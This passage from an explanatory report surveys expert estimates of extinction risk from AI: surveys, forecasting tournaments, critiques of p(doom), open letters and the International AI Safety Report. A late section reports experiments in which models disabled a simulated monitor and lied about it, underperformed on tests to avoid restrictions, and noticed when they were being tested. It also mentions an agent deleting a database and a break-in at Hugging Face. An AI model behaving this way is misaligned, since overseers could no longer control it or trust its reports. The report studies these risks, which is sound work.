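Field's study included a small experiment that might have helped to separate these explanations. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short text and rated the statements again. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid progress towards superintelligence, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could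 easily have missed a real effect.

Arguments changed some newcomers' minds at the Harvard event, but researchers who ignore the subject might react differently from people who chose to attend. Newcomers in the 2023 ESPAI gave the same median as everyone else, so being new to the subject doesn't make researchers dismiss the risk. Both explanations are probably partly true. To find out how much each matters, someone could offer a course on AI safety to a large group of researchers, choose at random who takes it first, and compare their views with those of researchers still waiting.

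Field's respondents agreed on more than the correlation suggests. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% said catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't fit easily into a debate between doomers and sceptics.

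### Asking specialists in AI risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative assembled a panel of experts who already worked on the dangers of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 of them between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, which involves repeated anonymous rounds.

In the first round, experts gave their estimates and could explain their reasons. The researchers then showed the panel the distribution of answers, along with the anonymous reasons. Experts could change their answers in the second round, and the researchers repeated the process for a third. This method lets people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior, and it exposes disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition. But it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and people may move towards the majority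 view just because they can see it. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Putting 20 points on catastrophic meant giving it a 20% chance. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no extra precautions was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

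These estimates cover catastrophes in general, not just extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or created a total surveillance state. Threats to humanity's existence were also included, but how much of each estimate they account for is unknown. The estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to the extinction scenario, was about 17%, or 9% assuming practical, affordable precautions.

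Adding the 18 figures together would not give the overall chance of disaster, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI helping someone make a biological weapon could fall under several of them. The figures are also means, so comparing them with the ESPAI's medians is misleading.

The experts' written comments on misaligned AI show that they disagreed about what they were rating. One thought today's tools were not advanced enough to create their own goals. Another said that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to finish a task is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one. A third expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social damage, with no single superintelligence involved. The repeated rounds revealed these differences without resolving them.

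The way the team recruited its experts probably raised the estimates. Almost all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and some had nominated themselves through a public form. They also rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this. The effect may extend beyond people who worry about superintelligence. Only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm, and they put the chance of an environmental catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 12% even with precautions, which is higher than the figure for misaligned AI.

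Each member of the panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they were experts on them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Power becoming concentrated in a few hands came second, with 24%, followed by large-scale disinformation. Relying too much on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by expected severity. So even specialists in AI risk don't worry most about whatever they rate as most severe. This is another reason not to treat the UCL team's open question as a measure of how serious researchers think extinction risk is.

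### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Estimates are higher still among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The ESPAI's latest median for a similar outcome was 10%, even though most versions of its question set no deadline.

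The leaders' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future after humans as we know them were gone. So even in this group, the 25% can't be read as an estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

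People who have built careers around existential risk unsurprisingly think it is high. One critic of the poll complained of an echo chamber, in which the organisers invite people who mostly share a set of ideas, give them essays promoting those ideas, and then report that leaders in the field agree. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays and that their views varied widely. That does not answer the complaint about who was invited, and the organisers themselves warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved special attention.

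Selection can also lower an average. Researchers who think a subject is nonsense rarely attend meetings about it, but those who think it urgent may leave universities and publish less, so surveys like UCL's may miss them. A survey limited to people who have studied extinction risk closely would rely mostly on those who found it worrying enough to study, while a survey limited to people who haven't would ask many of them to judge an argument they don't know.

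The leaders' priorities were also harder to predict than their probability estimates. When the organisers asked how the field should change its use of resources, 43 of the 59 wanted to put more into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance, they slightly favoured putting less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Because the question was about changes to the current use of resources and not about which danger is greatest, they may have thought that this work already gets enough attention compared with the rest.

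In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Their answers covered almost the whole range of opinion. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group refused to give a number because they thought people know far too little to estimate one.

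## Forecasting panels and whether the risk can be given a number

Some of the Nordic experts refused to put a number on the risk because they thought people knew too little. Forecasters put numbers on uncertain events all the time. Superforecasters count as experts because they have predicted other events, mostly in politics and economics, more accurately than most people. They may know nothing about how a neural network learns, but it makes sense to consult them because knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good predictions about it, and because few superforecasters depend on AI for their careers.

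### Scoring a forecast

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying superforecasters, realised early on that many experts make predictions too vague to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". The warning has no deadline and doesn't define a crisis, so nobody can show that it was wrong. Tetlock therefore had forecasters predict something measurable by a set date, then waited to see whether they were right.

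The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. If *p* is the probability someone gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. A person who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

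Judging a forecaster takes many questions with known answers, because one correct guess may be luck. Most of the questions on which superforecasters earned their records had answers within two years.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and had to explain them in writing. The institute offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

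It counted AI as causing extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| AI causes human extinction by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of that gap may come from who took part. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

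The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest earned the best scores. Those who scored well also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters did better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

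Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format, including one who recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime.

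The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, using video calls and a smaller group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31, and both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 only went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

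The institute asked both groups to find questions, mostly answerable by 2030, that would do most to bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. Much of their disagreement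 about extinction this century is therefore about how fast the world can change.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

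This seems to favour the experts' view of the risk, but their accuracy across all 38 questions was almost the same as the superforecasters'. The experts were even further off than the superforecasters on green hydrogen, for example, expecting it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 when it cost $7.50. The individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. The institute found no link between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so we can't tell from the results which group to believe about 2100.

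After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, more than four times their estimate without that assumption. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Learning that AI is improving faster than expected should therefore make superforecasters more worried, but even their 1% is half of the experts' original estimate.

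### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts on this panel, known as LEAP, include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work at AI companies. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

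The table shows the median answers and those from 2022, when the tournament used the same death toll. The panel experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the panel superforecasters' figures come from Insider.gr's account of the Bloomberg article.

| AI kills over 10% of humanity by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
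| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Extinction would almost certainly involve a disaster on this scale, so someone who gives the disaster a 5% chance should put extinction at 5% or less. The 2026 experts gave lower figures than the 2022 experts, but this doesn't mean that experts have become less worried, because the two groups differ. The tournament's 30 AI experts included specialists in AI's dangers, while the panel covers a much wider range of professions. The superforecasters' estimates are easier to compare. Those for 2050 and 2100 have hardly changed, but the estimate for 2030 is ten times higher, even though 2030 is now much closer.

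The institute's summary reports the public's estimate only for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, the experts 62%, and the superforecasters, who are supposed to be the calmest of the three groups, 70%. By the MIT panel's definition, $100 billion of damage would be a catastrophe.

The estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of the larger disaster at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures are 5% and 10%. The rapid scenario now deserves more weight than many panellists gave it. In the panel's first report, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium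 Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026.

### A forecast mistaken for a probability

The same first report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, pick each as the closest to reality, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was.

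The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes. A pollster who expects a party to get 23% of the vote doesn't think it has a 23% chance of winning. A panellist could likewise be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario while thinking it very unlikely that most of them would. The chosen scenario also only had to be the closest match, so a panellist might choose the rapid one, in which AI develops new cures for cancer, even if AI had not yet cured anything.

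Readers pointed out both problems. The institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It didn't try to work out the probability of that scenario, which nobody can recover from the answers.

The institute has since asked a similar question in a way that does produce a probability. In spring 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80% for both groups. If it happens, the experts expect it around 2050 and the superforecasters around 2047.

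### Guesswork with a percentage attached

Some critics think the numbers are made up, even when the wording is careful. Shendruk calls p(doom), which began as forum shorthand, "a hunch with a percent sign". Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology and Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo also regard it as guesswork. Their complaint covers several problems: there is no base rate to start from, nobody can properly score the prediction afterwards, and many of the numbers have no clear definition or date.

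A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that there is no such base rate for extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. We can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid without a past case because physics describes how asteroids move, but there is no such theory for AI.

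The 2023 debate shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Their estimates ended up more than a hundred times apart.

The lack of a base rate is a good reason not to trust anyone's exact figure, whether low or high. An estimate of 0.1% has no more data behind it than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Small estimates may also depend more on how people express them. In the institute's own experiment, estimates fell nearly a million-fold when people answered in odds, though it didn't test superforecasters.

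Shendruk goes too far when she says that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. On the tournament's short-range questions, educated members of the public did far worse than the typical participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts also made them much more accurate, contrary to her claim that combining hunches is useless. Nobody knows whether either advantage carries over to forecasts of extinction.

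It is hard to find out whether the experts' or the superforecasters' estimate is more accurate, because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts and we would learn very little from survival. Suppose someone thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2100. If humanity is still here in 2100, that person should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only 50.7%, because survival was likely under both figures.

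Harford suggests learning from smaller disasters, since people survive them and can count the losses. For example, the panel was asked about an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts put the chance of one by 2031 at about one in six, so anyone who is badly wrong about it may find out soon. But someone who forecasts accidents well could still be wrong about superintelligence, the part of the problem that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

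Missing definitions and dates are much easier to fix, and the tournament and the panel supplied both. People can still get them wrong when they repeat an estimate. Shendruk changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", and the Forecasting Research Institute reports Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, although his well-known range covered a wider kind of catastrophe.

### Why people estimate the risk anyway

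Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety and which models to restrict, and doing nothing is also a decision. A minister who rejects a precaution because extinction is "unlikely" is relying on a rough estimate without saying what it is. "Unlikely" could mean one in five or one in a million, which would justify very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That seems sensible because most people estimate that the chance is close to zero.

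A rough number can be enough for some decisions. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk that AI kills 800 million people by 2050 would prevent 1.6 million deaths on average if the panel experts' estimate of 2% is right, and about 700,000 if the superforecasters' 0.88% is. Either figure would justify a large expense, so the two groups could agree on the precaution without settling whose estimate is right.

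In 2022, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats.

More restrictive measures are harder to justify with a rough number. Stopping all work on advanced AI might look reasonable if the risk is 20% but excessive if it is 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open models, because of a number it can't explain to them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. A government could meet part of their objection by publishing the reasons behind an estimate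 and checking whether a policy would still make sense if the estimate were ten times lower.

### The same number from 241 language models

A number can also gain authority because people keep hearing it. Julian Kauk of the University of Jena reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 241 language models, from 33 developers, gave closely matching answers to the ESPAI question, with a median of 10.0%.

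If the models were 241 independent experts, the margin of error on their average would be only about 0.6 percentage points either way, but Kauk concludes that their answers are not independent judgements. The models' shared training text probably includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, as we would expect if they were repeating a familiar figure. Someone who cites a survey and then a chatbot in support of 10% may be counting the same opinions twice.

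Repetition may not explain everything. The most expensive models, which are usually the most capable, gave estimates of about 13%, compared with 7% for the cheapest. Some models have also become good forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models still did significantly worse than a group of experts on 464 questions. By July 2026, however, a model had matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test. That September, the institute asked four leading models how likely it was that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, three times the human experts' figure.

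As with the superforecasters, doing well on questions that people can soon check doesn't prove that the models can predict extinction. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without the published estimates still give similar answers.

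## Joint statements and scientific assessments

Experts can also express a view without giving a number, by signing a joint statement or helping to write a scientific assessment. Signatures show that some experts hold a view, and anyone can look up who signed, but they don't show what share of experts agree. Survey organisers can estimate that share, even when most people don't reply, because they start with a list of people to ask. If 350 AI researchers sign a warning, they make up about 0.2% of the people on the UCL team's list, but nobody knows whether the rest agree, disagree or never heard about it.

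In an assessment, specialists read the published research and judge how well it supports a claim. The size of the team doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and a good assessment records the contributors' disagreements.

### The 2023 extinction statement

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, suggested putting the warning into a single sentence because more people would agree to one than to a long letter. The Center for AI Safety published it as the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signers say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't say how likely extinction is, or when or how it might happen, and they don't ask anyone to stop building AI. So Moshe Vardi could sign it although he considers extinction very unlikely. The organisers write in a preamble that people find it difficult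 to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to show them how many others take those risks seriously.

More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and writers of the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders did. The list also includes the musician Grimes, whose signature is not evidence of expert opinion, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, who can at least judge how serious a risk must be to rank with those in their own fields. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person,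 a sensible precaution because pranksters had added false names to the call for a pause two months earlier.

The organisers claimed more for the statement than its signers had agreed to. They titled the press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signers had compared the priority of the risks, not their size. They also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that.

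The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". That is a reasonable objection to the executives' signatures, but it doesn't explain why Russell, Bengio and dozens of other professors not employed by AI companies also signed.

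### The reply from BCS

Eight days after the extinction statement appeared, BCS, a British professional body for computing, began collecting signatures for a letter to counter "AI doom". The published text begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and says AI will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The other two sentences are about Britain leading the way in professional standards, so that "Coded in Britain" becomes a byword for ethical AI.

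It is unclear how many people signed because of the denial. BCS's sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, stated that signatories agreed Britain could help lead on international standards. Someone who cared about standards and had no firm opinion on extinction might well have signed. The condition about getting decisions right also makes the disagreement with the 2023 statement smaller than it looks, since most people who fear extinction think good decisions could prevent it.

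More than 1,370 people signed, about four times as many as had signed the extinction statement when it came out. The larger count doesn't show that more experts were sceptical, because BCS could invite its tens of thousands of members, and its signatories were as mixed as the extinction statement's. They included Austin Tate and Max Bramer, both emeritus professors who had specialised in AI, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, but also entrepreneurs and the head of a think tank. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* described them all as experts.

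BCS also had an interest in the matter. It awards professional qualifications in computing, and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI. The letter is therefore open to the same suspicion as the executives' signatures on the 2023 statement.

### A call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, followed its 2023 call for a pause with a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control.

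The statement itself doesn't mention extinction, but its introduction ends a list of concerns that people have raised, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security, with "even potential human extinction". A person could sign because of any of these concerns, or because the public has not agreed to the building of superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signers, and they presumably don't share all of Hinton's reasons.

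The website has listed more than 71,000 signatures, some 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of the signers can't be AI researchers, so the total is evidence about public support for a ban. People who warn about AI usually have to show that experts agree it is dangerous. The signers use the word "consensus" to shift the burden of proof to the companies, which would have to show that experts agree it is safe. Disagreement among experts then counts against building it.

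### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website soon listed 1,171 signers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to a blog post by Willison (2026).

The signers say their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want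 a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares objected that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while some of the signers meant machines that replace humanity.

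The signers' views differed a great deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but wrote elsewhere that "I'm not in favor of stopping". Marcus Williams, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who have all warned of extinction, signed too. An outside observer told Nolan that the letter showed "strong consensus" that the world should be able to slow AI down if it ever needs to.

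This letter is unusual because outsiders can roughly estimate what share of the workforce signed. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers and estimated that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division, and about 4% overall. Thezvi adds that the share was much higher among the most senior people. The 4% figure doesn't show that the other 96% opposed the letter. Some may not have seen it in its first day, and the LinkedIn figures include sales and office staff who may have had no opinion.

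The first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers. Almost half worked at Anthropic, so the letter represents that company's staff much better than the others'. Nearly a quarter (267) signed anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which made it safer for their employees to sign and makes each signature weaker evidence of independent conviction. Even so, the letter shows that worry about losing control of AI isn't limited to outsiders and a few disgruntled employees, though it doesn't show how many signers expect extinction.

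### A refereed argument

In the May 2024 *Science* article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 others made a more detailed case than signing a one-sentence statement requires. They argued that companies are trying to build systems that act on their own, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the right goals, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. They wrote that this could lead to mass death and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

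The extinction warning has appeared in *Science*, one of the world's leading refereed journals, so it is wrong to say that scientists have left the subject to companies and bloggers. But the article ran in the journal's policy section. Reviewers and editors can check whether such an argument is coherent and cites its sources fairly, but they can't check a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. The article also acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how to manage extreme risks. Its authors included people who were not AI scientists, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

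Many of the same people signed or co-wrote these documents, so treating each one as separate evidence counts some experts three times. Bengio and Hinton signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and co-wrote the *Science* article. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who also works at Meta, signed in 2023 and 2026 and co-wrote the same article.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment. The project, which Bengio chairs, began with the AI summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

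Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government or individual contributor. It is therefore misleading to describe the report as the work of 30 countries, as people often do. The United States had a panel member in 2024. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back it.

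Not all the contributors believed in extinction risk. The writers included two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Sayash Kapoor, who thinks probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell, Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the ESPAI because he found its questions too alarmist. Reviewers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from civil society groups such as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The organisers had excluded companies from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest.

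The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition dropped these as separate topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. Critics who think extinction distracts from present harms can point to this change. The 2026 edition explained that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, would cover the wider concerns. It kept chapters on fraud, fake sexual images and jobs, so it did not ignore present harms, but a government that reads only this report will learn little about discrimination.

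### How the writers handled disagreement

For the 2024 edition, the organisers tried to get the advisory panel to agree, and any member who still objected could have the objection printed at the back. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records objections from only one person, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone "excessively negative", worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and wanted more on human rights.

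The 2026 edition has no such section. Its writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", and they describe disagreements between experts in the text. This is better for explaining why people disagree, but readers can't tell who on the panel objected to what or, for example, whether the Chinese nominee thought the pages on loss of control went too far or not far enough.

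On those pages, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second, without endorsing either or giving a probability.

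Scientific assessments explain what experts disagree about. For people to lose control of an AI system, it would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Experts who agree about today's models can still disagree about whether future models will meet each of these conditions.

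### The evidence on loss of control

Much of the evidence comes from experiments designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

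Other results are more reassuring. Agents often failed on long tasks, lost track of what they were doing and couldn't reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. When models behaved deceptively, they usually failed in basic ways or somebody noticed. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, but reported that the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

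They judge overall that there is "insufficient evidence" to determine whether the behaviour seen so far would grow into a loss of control in more capable systems. Both sides can quote the assessment selectively. A sceptic can say that an international team found the evidence insufficient, without mentioning that it is also insufficient to rule the danger out. Someone raising the alarm can say that the team listed extinction among the possible outcomes, but leave out that it reported this as the opinion of some experts.

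The report covers only research published before December 2025, and part of its description is already out of date. It said that dangerous behaviour of this kind had appeared in specific laboratory settings but not consistently in real use. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July affected a real company's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to Nolan, so it was not a loss of control under the report's definition. But it weakens the argument that such behaviour occurs only when researchers arrange it.

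### How climate scientists measured agreement

People who say that experts agree about AI are often thinking of climate change, where there is much more evidence of agreement than signed statements. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published in *Science* an analysis of 928 abstracts of refereed papers on global climate change from 1993 to 2003. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was causing most of the recent warming. A quarter dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position, and none rejected that view.

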